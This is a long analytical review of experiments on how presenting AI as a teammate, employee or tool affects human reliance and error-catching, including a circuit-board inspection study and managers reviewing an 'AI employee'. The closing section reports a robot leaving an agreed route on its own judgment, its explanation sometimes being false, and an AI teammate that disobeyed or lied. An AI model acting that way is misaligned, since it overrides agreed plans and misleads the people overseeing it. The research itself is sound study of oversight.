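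The researchers measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The videos made no significant difference overall. People agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% with no video. The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not make them agree with Theta noticeably more often.

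Using Theta also seemed to weaken some of those beliefs. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive abilities before the questions gave an average of 5.83, while those who rated them afterward gave 5.41. The drop was similar in the tool group. Theta was unusually unreliable, so a better system might not have had this effect, but the result supports the idea that experience with a system can counteract the way it was introduced.

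People were more careful when Theta's explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with it 62% of the time, compared with 85% when the explanation was consistent. After the machine video, agreement with contradictory explanations was even lower, at 57%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

The machine video's effect may have come mostly from its explanation of how a language model produces text, rather than from the word "machine". Someone who knows that the model predicts one word after another has a reason to expect contradictions. The tool video did not have this effect, so the experiment does not support the idea that calling an AI a tool is enough to make people careful. A company could explain how its system works and still call it a teammate, but the experiment did not test that combination.

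People who rejected a contradictory explanation were sometimes wrong to do so, because half of these explanations came with the right recommendation. When Theta's recommendation was wrong, people agreed with it about 80% of the time, compared with 71% when it was right, a difference that may be due to chance (p = .056). The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people could not answer, and Theta gave no sources to check, so they did not test in their main analysis whether the videos changed how people responded to wrong recommendations.

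A manager reviewing a budget can check it against the invoices and last year's figures. A manager who thinks of the AI as a capable teammate might not bother, or might look more closely because a teammate's work reflects on the whole team. The students who read about a newcomer and the people in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, by contrast, had no work to inspect. We also can't tell from the greater trust and warmer messages in the live experiment whether anyone noticed a mistake.

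None of these experiments measured recall with errors that people could find, unlike the study by Wiles and colleagues, in which managers reviewed documents from an "AI employee".

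## Quality inspection with a robot partner

Most of the experiments on labels measured what people thought of an AI. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) instead measured what share of defects people found. Students searched images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot teammate had supposedly checked them. Both groups searched for about the same time and said they had tried hard, but the students who followed the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than those who worked alone.

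### Checking boards after a robot

The 42 students each inspected 320 images, which took about 90 minutes. The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects, such as cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. About three quarters of the boards had no defect.

Every image stayed blurred except inside a small square that the student moved across the board with the mouse. The software recorded how much of each board the student had uncovered and how long the search took.

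The robot was an industrial arm called Panda. All the students watched it move a webcam in its gripper over a tray of boards, then worked behind a partition. The 20 students in the team group were told that Panda would send them its results to double-check. They saw its red marks on the boards, and had to add any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The other 22 students believed that Panda was inspecting a different set of boards, and they saw no marks. The researchers had scripted the marks, and Panda did not actually inspect any boards.

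The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the fourth. The team group had to find only the five unmarked defects for themselves, so the comparison between the groups depends on those five.

### Equal effort and fewer defects found

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects that the robot had missed, a recall of 85%, which was close to their recall of about 80% over the whole experiment. Students in the team group found 3.30, or 66%, so they missed more than twice as many.

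Both groups appeared to put in similar effort. Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference in how much of the board they inspected or how long they took. Average coverage stayed between 87.5% and 92%, and the time per image fell with practice from about 19 seconds to about 11. Both groups also agreed that they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. A factory would not have noticed the problem by tracking its inspectors' hours or asking them how careful they had been.

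The difference in detection is less certain than the reported p-value of .029 suggests. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to a p-value of about .07 in the usual two-sided test, so the researchers seem to have used a one-sided test, which tests only for a loss. This is defensible because they had predicted a loss, but the evidence is not strong. Scores varied more in the team group (standard deviation of 1.59, against 0.92), so the robot may have made some students much less attentive and had little effect on others.

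The groups may also have differed from the start. Cymek and colleagues recruited them through two separately named studies, one on human–robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so people knew in advance whether they would work with a robot. Students who sign up for a study of visual inspection might be better at inspection or more interested in it.

Even with the lower recall, the robot helped overall. In the last block it marked 19 defects and the students found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22 out of 24, assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 19 per block. If the team group had found unmarked defects as well as the solo group did, the total would have been about 23. Inattention therefore removed only part of the benefit of a second inspection. Whether a factory can accept that loss depends on how much harm the remaining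 defects do and whether it was counting on the human check to catch them.

### Looking without attending

Cymek and colleagues had expected the team group to search less of each board, or to search faster. It did neither, so they suggest that the students kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They point to an earlier experiment in which people opened the information that would have exposed an automated assistant's error, but missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. In another study, most airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

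This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention directly. The mouse data show what a student could see but not where the student was looking. Someone could sweep the square over a whole board while looking mainly at a red mark. The statistical tests of area and time also left out the fourth block, the only one where the team group could miss anything. The evidence of equal effort therefore comes mostly from the period before the robot made mistakes.

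Practice may also explain part of the gap. By the fourth block, the solo students had found nearly 60 defects, while the team group had not yet had an unmarked defect to find. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this low-prevalence effect in mammography and baggage screening. Airports counter it by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images, so that screeners find something more often. The team group might have found more of the five defects if the robot had missed a few earlier.

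### Social loafing or automation complacency

Cymek and colleagues designed the experiment to look for social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task in a group than alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined them. Loafing is a loss of motivation, and it is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, or when one person's work duplicates another's.

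Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it has been reliable. It can affect someone working alone, such as a driver who becomes complacent about a fuel gauge but is as motivated as ever to reach the next town. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research that treats complacency as people giving less attention to the channels that a machine handles.

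The circuit-board experiment can't separate these explanations. Both predict that people will miss defects after Panda has marked 240 boards perfectly, because a partner's good record encourages both loafing and complacency. The similar search times and search areas count against loafing in its ordinary sense, as Cymek and colleagues acknowledge. The case for loafing then depends on a drop in mental effort that they did not measure. Complacency fits the results somewhat better, but the researchers did not ask students how reliable they thought Panda was.

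Accounts of the experiment have invoked both social loafing and complacency. Reynolds (2023), in *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off*, a digest for the British Psychological Society, took the result as evidence of social loafing. Interviewed by Pinker for *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Cymek called people "over-reliant on the system", which is closer to complacency. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, blur the distinction further by using "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindless acceptance of a machine's recommendations.

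The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If inspectors are loafing, a manager could make each person's contribution visible by recording which defects they find. That might do little for an inspector who is trying hard but no longer expects the robot to be wrong, and who may need to see it fail. An experiment could test both remedies by having the robot make early mistakes for some people and holding others individually responsible for missed defects.

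A partner's good record can make people check less carefully even when the partner is human. Cymek describes a study in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Cymek also ran an experiment very similar to the one with Panda, but with a supposed human as the first inspector. Fifty-seven people searched 320 images for the letter E, a task that simulated reading mammograms. Those who went second saw the first inspector's marks, which were perfect for three blocks and missing in the fourth, leaving nine letters to find. They found 3.05 on average, which was not significantly different from the 3.21 found by people working alone. The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, who knew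 that someone would see their results, but not significantly less than people working alone.

This doesn't mean that a human partner is safer than a robot. The letters were so hard to see that people working alone found only about a third of them, so performance had less room to drop. The sudden disappearance of all marks may also have alerted the second inspectors, who searched slightly more of each image in the last block. Panda, by contrast, kept marking most of the defects, so students had less reason to suspect a change.

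### The missing comparison with a tool

The experiment with Panda provides even less evidence about the effect of the word "teammate", because the comparison group had no partner at all. Cymek and colleagues showed everyone the robot, so its presence in the room probably doesn't explain the result. But only the team group saw its marks, had its picture on the screen and worked under the heading "Double-Check" instead of "Quality Control". The marks could have reduced attention whatever the researchers called the robot, and no group saw the same marks from a robot described as a tool.

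The students may not have felt like part of a team, since they never communicated with Panda. Cymek and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was unlikely to produce a strong group feeling, and they recommend that later studies measure whether people feel part of a team, as Nass and colleagues did in the 1990s.

### Other tests of loafing with robots and AI

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the circuit-board experiment. Other studies of loafing use different tasks and measures, and their results are mixed.

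Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people packed cotton balls into gift bags. They filled about as many bags with a robot partner as they did alone, but tended to report less effort with the robot. In the circuit-board study, by contrast, people reported the same effort but performed worse. Siemon and Wank (2021), in *Collaboration With AI-Based Teammates*, found that people wrote shorter and less detailed contributions when they worked with an AI teammate, but their ratings of effort did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire about effort would have missed the change, as it would have with the circuit boards.

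Newer studies give little support to the idea that AI partners always make people lazy. *Idle Minds* (Elshan, de Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which AI's effect on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. So the same AI might affect a novice and an expert differently.

In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) observed 28 people who brainstormed in groups of four with a chatbot. Some left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate loss of effort. People also have a better reason to keep working when they brainstorm than when they inspect, because a new idea is useful even if the chatbot has already produced ten good ones, whereas a second search of a faultless board finds nothing.

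Effort may also shift between parts of a job. Universität Hamburg's *Publication Success in journal Business & Information Systems Engineering (BISE)* (2025) describes interviews with 21 professionals who said they put less effort into some parts of their work when they used generative AI, but considerable energy into steering it. These are self-reports, though, and the students who missed a third of Panda's errors also said they had worked hard.

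A much larger experiment found that motivation can fall even when people do not trust the AI. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes how researchers showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same three advertising slogans, attributed either to AI software or to a marketing professional. About 26% of all participants volunteered a slogan of their own, but those who thought the slogans came from AI were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so. They also rated the slogans as less creative and had less trust in AI's ability to write them. Complacency can't easily explain this result, because the AI had no record of reliability and people thought less of its work. But writing an optional slogan is very different from checking for errors, and the experiment compared AI with a human rather than AI presented as a teammate with AI presented as a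 tool.

People sometimes contribute almost as much when a partner is an AI as they do with human partners. In an experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people decided how many tokens to put into a shared pot. They gave only a few tokens less in groups labelled as including an AI than in groups labelled as human.

Reviewers can also perform poorly outside laboratory studies of loafing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. The physicians' expertise did not guarantee effective oversight, but it is unclear from this figure alone whether they were complacent, unmotivated or short of time.

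*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes the most direct test of the teammate label, two studies of 400 participants each that compared an AI presented as a teammate with one presented as an analytical tool. In the first, people screened venture capital investments. In the second, they moderated online content under high or low accountability, to test whether having to answer for their work would counteract the label. According to the title, the teammate presentation "induces social loafing", but the description omits the effect sizes and how the studies measured loafing. If the teammate group only spent less time, they may have saved effort without missing anything.

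## Managers reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Unlike the circuit-board study, the experiment by Wiles and colleagues includes a comparison with a tool. Managers in finance and human resources (HR) reviewed the same flawed documents, which were presented as the work of an AI tool, the "AI employee" ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

Overall, managers checked ALEX-3's documents about as well as the tool's. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on an org chart checked ALEX-3's documents less well than the tool's. Some press coverage has reported only the second result, as if it applied to all managers.

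### Which companies put AI agents on a chart

The 1,261 managers came from an expert network, a firm that finds professionals for research. All worked in the private sector and reviewed budgets, job descriptions or similar documents at least once a quarter. About two thirds were directors, vice presidents or executives. In a first survey, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on a chart.

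The second figure is imprecise because the survey asked about "org and/or work charts", so a yes could mean a box under a manager's name or an entry in a workflow diagram. It also counts managers rather than companies. Of the managers with agents on a chart, 31% worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others.

At these companies, 76% of managers said the company presents AI as a tool, compared with 56% elsewhere, and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate, compared with 24%. These companies seem to talk about AI more in every way. Their managers were also more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%), which makes their later results more striking.

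### Five documents in twenty minutes

About a week after the survey, in January 2026, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 813, 261 read the tool introduction, 274 the AI-employee introduction and 278 the human one. Finance managers reviewed budgets and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. They had 20 minutes to review as many of the five documents as they could, and marked problems by highlighting, flagging and commenting.

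The main measure of their work was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that point to real errors. Suppose the documents contain ten errors, and a manager flags six passages, four of which are really wrong. Recall is 4/10, or 40%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

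The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two numbers. A manager who flags every line has perfect recall but poor precision, and one who flags only one obvious mistake has perfect precision but poor recall, so neither scores well.

The F1 results cover only 713 managers. They exclude managers who submitted no review and those who flagged nothing, including any who approved everything at a glance. Managers failed to submit at about the same rate under all three introductions, so leaving out those who didn't submit probably did not cause the differences in F1 between the introductions.

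The researchers measured escalation in two ways. They first asked managers whether they would like someone else to review the documents too. Asking for this had no penalty, and nearly everyone said yes (98% in the tool group at companies without agents on a chart). The researchers then attached a reward to the choice. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. With the reward attached, only 45% of the same group asked for another review.

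Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

### No clear effect on the average manager

In the March 2026 version of the paper, the average F1 score was 0.48 when the AI was introduced as a tool and 0.003 lower when it was introduced as an employee. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.03. This rules out a large average effect, but the employee label could still have lowered the F1 score by up to about 8%. Paid requests for review were 2 percentage points higher with the employee introduction, which could easily be due to chance. Managers also assigned 3 points more accountability to the AI system, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

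Most managers noticed how the AI had been introduced. When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group and about 89% of the AI-employee group answered correctly. Inattention therefore doesn't explain why managers checked ALEX-3's work about as well as others checked the tool's. The introduction also affected how managers felt about managing an AI employee. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable doing so, and the figure was 11 points higher in the AI-employee group.

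Managers in the tool group caught only 41% of the errors on average. They were reviewing documents from an imaginary company under time pressure, so this is weak evidence of how well they do their real jobs. But if a company's reviewers miss more than half of the errors whatever its AI is called, those misses are a bigger problem than the label.

### Where the company already has AI on the chart

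Wiles and colleagues then looked separately at managers who had said in the first survey that their company lists AI agents on a chart. These are the results for that subgroup, with the second and third columns calculated by adding each estimated effect to the tool group's average:

| Measure | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 37% | 30% | 42% |
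| Precision | 70% | 62% | 72% |
| Asked for review under the ticket terms | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to self | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19 | 27 | about 0 |

With the AI-employee introduction, F1 was 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than in the tool group, a 16% drop. Paid requests for review were 22 percentage points higher, a 44% increase. Managers assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. At companies without agents on a chart, F1 was slightly higher for ALEX-3 than for the tool and paid requests were slightly lower, but neither difference was significant.

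The share of flags that were false alarms seems to have risen, though this fall in precision is less certain than the fall in recall. The rise looks more like careless reading than leniency, because a lenient manager would let ALEX-3's small mistakes pass and flag only clear ones, so fewer of the flags should be false alarms. Careless reading would mean that the managers let errors stand because they had not seen them.

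### Why a chart might make the label credible

Wiles and colleagues attribute the split between companies to institutional credibility, the formal backing that keeps managers from dismissing the label "AI employee" as empty words. They draw on the sociologists Meyer and Rowan's 1970s work on how formal structures shape what people in an organisation take for granted. At a company where an agent already has a job description and a place on the organisation chart, the label describes an ordinary arrangement. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that one such agent had performance targets and was "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

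The difference could also come from experience. Managers who have worked with an agent for months without serious trouble may have learned to check such systems lightly, and the introduction may remind them of that agent. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles similarly suggests that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad agent. This would be the kind of complacency that Panda's good record may have produced, and the chart would only indicate which managers had that experience.

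Complacency doesn't explain the requests for review well, though. Managers who thought ALEX-3 was reliable should have seen less need for a second opinion, yet more of them asked for one. They also didn't report more confidence in signing off. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road" because they felt the work already wasn't their job.

An experiment could separate the effect of experience with an AI agent from the effect of listing it on the org chart. Managers at companies without AI agents would work with one for some weeks, and the experimenters would put the agent on the chart for only half of them. If the listing itself matters, that half should check the agent's work less carefully, even though both groups have seen work of the same quality.

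### Passing the work on, or admitting a poor check

In a later version of the paper, which Ragnar Heil summarised on a blog in November 2026, Wiles and colleagues call the pattern a "hot potato" effect. They point out that asking for another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, and may reduce the manager's share of the blame if an error is found.

The ticket terms don't show that this was the motive. The paid request was a bet on the manager's own performance, though the paper describes it as costly. Average recall in the subgroup was 37% even with the tool introduction, so many managers would have gained tickets by making the request, and those who knew they had skimmed ALEX-3's budgets had good reason to make it.

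Wiles and colleagues also checked whether each manager's decision to request review matched their performance. A decision matched if a manager with low recall asked for review or one with high recall declined it. In the subgroup, matches rose from about 51% when the AI was introduced as a tool to about 68% when it was introduced as an employee. By this standard, managers made better decisions about escalation when they thought an AI employee had drafted the work. Part of the gain is automatic, because most managers caught fewer than half of the errors and almost any increase in requests would therefore produce more matches. Still, the result counts against the idea that managers were asking for help they did not need.

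However, managers who had reviewed ALEX-3's work were not clearly less confident about signing off, though we would expect them to be if they knew their check was poor. A better test of whether people pay to share the blame would offer a second review at the same fixed price to good and bad reviewers.

Whether the extra reviews make up for the weaker checks depends on how many of the remaining errors the second reviewer catches. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of them, the same share that a manager catches when the AI is introduced as a tool, and that requests for review are unrelated to how well the first manager did. When the AI is introduced as a tool, the first manager catches 37% of the errors and half of the documents get a second review, so the two reviewers together catch about 49%. When it is introduced as an employee, the first manager catches only 30%, but 72% of the documents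 get a second review. The total is again about 49%, but the company pays for 22 more reviews per hundred documents.

If the second reviewer relaxes because someone has already checked, and catches only 25% of the remaining errors, the totals are about 45% and 43%. The company then pays for more reviews and finds slightly fewer errors. These figures are only illustrations because, according to Heil's summary, Wiles and colleagues did not observe any later review or the documents' final quality.

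### Responsibility that the AI cannot bear

The shift in accountability widens the gap between whom managers see as responsible and who can face consequences. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a manager who told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong at that company, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles told HCAMag that someone who makes an error in a spreadsheet blames themselves, but might start blaming the spreadsheet if everyone called it Steve.

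The wedge may also affect the quality of the work. When a manager reads a human employee's draft a little less closely, the employee's fear of sanctions may make up for some of the lost scrutiny, but ALEX-3 has no such incentive. Matthew Kropp, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultant who worked on the study, argued in an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) that a person has to be responsible for the process.

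In the subgroup, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work still assigned more responsibility to themselves (42 points) than to the AI system (27). Their answers depend on the list of options. A human Alex belongs under "my team", and across all managers the team's share was about 12 points higher with the human introduction than with the tool introduction. ALEX-3 could fit under either "my team" or "the AI system", so the 27 points may understate what managers assigned to it.

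The study doesn't establish whether managers checked less carefully because they felt less responsible. The researchers expected this, and both changes appeared in the same subgroup. But they asked about accountability only after the review, and their published analysis doesn't test whether the managers who took less responsibility were the ones who missed more errors. A manager who had rushed the review might have blamed ALEX-3 afterwards as an excuse. In the experiment with the robot Chip, how much people relied on their partner was almost unrelated to how responsible they felt, so the link can't be assumed here. Experiments on mistakes made jointly by people and machines test more directly how people divide blame.

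### The title did not bring more authority

After the review, managers recommended how much authority an assistant like the one they had worked with should have, from full autonomy to no use at all. Wiles and colleagues counted how many would let it make at least some decisions without human intervention, which is the experiment's closest measure of how much discretion managers grant.

At companies without agents on a chart, 41% of managers in the tool group would allow this. The human-employee introduction raised the figure by 25 points, to about two thirds. The AI-employee introduction raised it by about 6 points, which was not significant. The result was almost the same at companies with agents on a chart, though that estimate is very imprecise. At companies without them, the data are compatible with a true increase of up to about 14 points, so the title may help an AI a little, though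 it clearly does much less than being human.

Managers were also more willing to coach Alex than the tool. About 85% of the tool group said they would give feedback to help the first draft's author improve. Introducing the author as a human raised this share by 8 points, while introducing it as an AI employee raised it by only 2. The introductions did not significantly affect whether managers would spend money on improving the AI system or on hiring, and close to 90% chose the AI in every group.

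When asked directly, the managers gave ALEX-3 hardly more authority than a tool, so they did not treat it as a junior colleague who had earned some independence. Yet managers in the subgroup let more of its errors through. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they kept their formal authority but gave up some real authority. A company that only asks its managers how much autonomy an agent should have would not notice this change.

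### How reliable is the subgroup result?

The direction of these effects is better supported than their size, because the subgroup was probably small. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on a chart, as in the first survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each introduction, and the F1 results cover even fewer. The paper's standard errors imply that the subgroup's true loss in F1 could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points, and its true rise in paid requests anywhere from about 8 to 36 points.

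Showing that the chart matters also requires the label's effect to differ between the two kinds of company. The evidence for such a difference is strongest for paid requests, where one this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. The figure is about 3% for F1 and between 5% and 10% for the two main shifts in accountability. The researchers tested many outcomes, which increases the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The result for requests would still be significant after a standard correction for ten tests, but the F1 result would not be after a correction for two.

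It also matters whether the researchers chose the subgroup before seeing the data, because researchers who find no average effect can usually divide a sample in several ways, and some of those divisions will show an effect by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists the main outcomes as error detection, escalation and delegation, confidence, governance preferences, and attitudes to AI. The public summary mentions neither organisational charts nor accountability, although the full analysis plan is confidential and may include them. According to Heil, the comparison by chart was not the main one that Wiles and colleagues registered. They did ask managers about charts before the experiment, so ALEX-3 could not have affected the answers, but the difference between subgroups could still be due to chance.

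Wiles and colleagues describe the comparison with the human-employee group as a kind of placebo test, because a company's use of AI agents should have little influence on how its managers treat a human subordinate. They report that the effects specific to the AI employee pass this test. In their main analysis, however, they assume that the human introduction had the same effect at companies with and without agents on a chart, and the separate estimates in the paper suggest that it did not. At companies without agents on a chart, the human introduction raised paid requests for review by 3 points and lowered managers' own share of accountability by 6 points, compared with the tool introduction. At companies with them, it lowered requests by 14 points and raised managers' share by 6.

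That 12-point gap in accountability, where the theory predicts none, is slightly larger than the 10-point gap for the AI employee. It may be noise, in which case noise of the same size could account for much of the AI result. It could also be real, if managers who work with AI agents distinguish more sharply between human and machine subordinates and take more responsibility for the human ones. In that case, the chart changes more than the credibility of the words "AI employee".

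Since nobody randomly assigned companies to put agents on their charts, some other feature of those companies or their managers might explain the result. Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis with three alternatives:

- Managers who used AI every day did not respond to the label significantly differently from other managers.
- Managers in the technology industry did not respond significantly differently from those in other industries.
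- At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the label shifted less accountability from managers to the AI than at smaller companies, the opposite of what company size would have to do to explain the result.

These checks make company size and general enthusiasm for AI less likely explanations, but they don't cover every difference between the subgroup and the other managers. Its members were more often in the lowest managerial rank in the sample (43% against 30%) and had a boss who encouraged them to use AI (71% against 53%). Junior managers might be quicker to ask for another review whatever their company's org chart looks like, and might react more strongly to the idea of supervising an AI.

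The experiment also can't separate the effect of the label from the effects of ALEX-3's name, manager and six months on the team. People have good reason to check a tool they have just started using, so the tool introduction may have raised accuracy as much as the AI-employee introduction lowered it. The human Alex was introduced with the same details as ALEX-3, and managers in the subgroup checked Alex's work at least as well as the tool's, so those details alone are not enough to weaken a check. They might still weaken it for an AI, if people treat six months without a failure as stronger evidence about software, which they expect to perform consistently, than about a new recruit.

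There is fairly good evidence that managers at these companies ask for more help with an AI employee's work, and suggestive evidence that they catch fewer errors. A company should see the second finding repeated before relying on the size of the effect. A larger experiment that recruits only managers with agents on their org charts could settle both questions, and could vary the agent's title separately from its name and tenure.

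### Why reports of the result differ

Different accounts give the loss of accuracy as 16%, 17% or 18%. The March version of the paper reports a 16% fall in F1, from 0.44. A July version, with a different subtitle, has the same figure, according to HCAMag. The version that Heil summarised in November, with a third subtitle, reports a 17% fall in errors detected.

The 18% figure comes from articles that members of the team wrote for the business press. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and their colleague Lisa Krayer, and reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". The two figures probably differ because the 18% measures errors caught, which is recall, while the 16% is a fall in F1. In the March version, recall fell by about 19%, from 37% to 30%, and a small change in the analysis could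 make that 17% or 18%.

Which managers these percentages describe matters much more than which percentage is used. Both apply only to companies with agents on an org chart, and depend on fewer than 200 of the more than 1,200 managers who took the first survey. Across the whole group of 813, F1 fell by less than 1%. BCG's summary attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers" and doesn't mention the subgroup. Rogelberg also leaves it out when reporting that people who reviewed the AI employee's document found fewer errors. Krass gives both results but describes the 16% as a reduction in "monitoring intensity", although the researchers measured how accurately managers found errors, not how hard they looked.

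Some of the other harms in these articles come from the survey rather than the experiment. Rogelberg reports 7% higher concern about being replaced and 10% lower trust in the group that reviewed the AI employee's work, but the paper associates greater job insecurity and lower trust with how managers said their leaders talk about AI. In the experiment, about 21% of the tool group worried that AI might threaten their jobs, and introducing the AI as an employee changed this by less than one percentage point. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), about an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that managers were 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when their leaders presented AI as people, which is also a comparison between companies.

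Such comparisons can't show that the word "employee" causes the worry. Rogelberg mentions the software company Lattice, which had laid off 15% of its staff before it announced in 2024 that it would onboard and manage AI "employees" like human ones. People at a company like that might fear for their jobs whatever it called its software. The same survey found that managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic and keener to adopt it. The articles about harm leave out this finding.

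Kropp told Rogelberg that companies hope to win acceptance for AI by giving it human traits, but that the study found no such benefit. The experiment supports him on the lack of benefit, since introducing AI as an employee did not significantly change managers' wish to adopt it. But about 89% of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI, which left little room for an increase. The label might have more effect on employees who are reluctant to use AI, and the experiment included few of them.

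## Robots and agents that depart from an agreed plan

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's budgets were looking for plain errors, but an agent can also depart from its instructions because circumstances have changed. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) examines how people's responses to such a departure depend on whether the agent explains it and how it turns out.

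### A change of route on a military mission

The 82 participants, mostly students, moved through a virtual landscape with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a drop zone before a supply helicopter arrived, and count red and blue barrels that might be bombs. The robot's job was to lead the way by the fastest safe route and cover its partner, who had to stay close.

Kox and colleagues call this goal-oriented delegation: telling a robot what to achieve and leaving it to work out how. This gives the robot a lot of discretion. But they also showed participants the planned route, which crossed a bridge, and told them that following it strictly was crucial because it had been agreed with the helicopter pilot. On a training mission, the robot kept to this route.

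On the actual mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view. Half the participants heard it announce that it had detected a faster way because the river had dried up. For the others, it said nothing. Half of each group later read on the screen that the riverbed was dry and that they had arrived two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had blocked the crossing, the supplies were lost and the mission had failed. This made four groups of 20 or 21 people.

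At four points in the mission, participants rated the robot's ability, its benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and its integrity. They noticed the change of route, rating how closely the robot followed the plan at an average of 6.3 out of 7 for the training mission and 3.8 for the actual one.

### How trust changed

Trust averaged 5.1 out of 7 before the turn. It then held steady among people who heard the explanation and fell among those who did not, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by the end of the mission but remained significant.

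The outcome had a larger effect. Once people knew the result, those whose mission had succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than those whose mission had failed. Failure reduced trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to limit the loss. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

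These figures imply that a silent robot whose detour worked ended up about 0.8 points higher than one that explained a failed detour. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .138), but it does not support the idea that people care more about good communication than results.

The robot made the same decision on the same information in every group. Judging that decision by its result is outcome bias, the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well. The same bias could affect a manager who discovers that an accounts-payable agent scheduled a mismatched invoice for payment. If the supplier turns out to be honest, the manager may conclude that the agent has good judgment, even if it was only lucky.

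The outcome's effect on perceived benevolence is less certain. People in the success groups already rated the robot as more benevolent before it left the route, when nobody knew the result, so part of the final difference must come from chance differences between the groups. The effect on perceived ability was larger and appeared only after people knew the result.

Explanations did not seem to add to people's workload, since participants who heard them did not report a heavier load or count the barrels less accurately. But they heard only a few short messages, and just one explained a departure. If an office agent explained every small departure, its manager could have to read more explanation than work.

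Only the robot that explained itself spoke, so its voice might have helped maintain trust. Kox and colleagues reply that spoken updates made no difference on the training mission, when everything went to plan. That makes the voice a less likely cause, but it could still reassure people when something unexpected happens. A robot that announced "right turn" without giving a reason would have been a better comparison.

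Participants also had to follow the robot wherever it went, so they could not insist on the bridge. The trust ratings therefore show how they felt about the departure, but not whether they would have accepted it if given a choice.

### When an explanation is wrong, or makes things worse

The robot's explanation was false for half of the people who heard it, because in their case the riverbed had not fully dried. They could not have known this before the result appeared, since they had seen and heard the same things as the people for whom it was true. The explanation therefore preserved trust without giving anyone a reason to think the robot deserved it.

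An explanation supports effective oversight only if people can check it. With a live picture of the river, participants could have used the same message to work out where to look. Reading the message more carefully would not have helped, because it was coherent. In the experiment with the invented AI system Theta, people were more careful when its explanations contradicted themselves, but an explanation can be wrong without contradicting itself.

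Research on human–AI teams found that an explanation increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. This may be because the purpose of an order can justify breaking it, whereas an AI that admits to lying gives people reason to doubt its explanation too.

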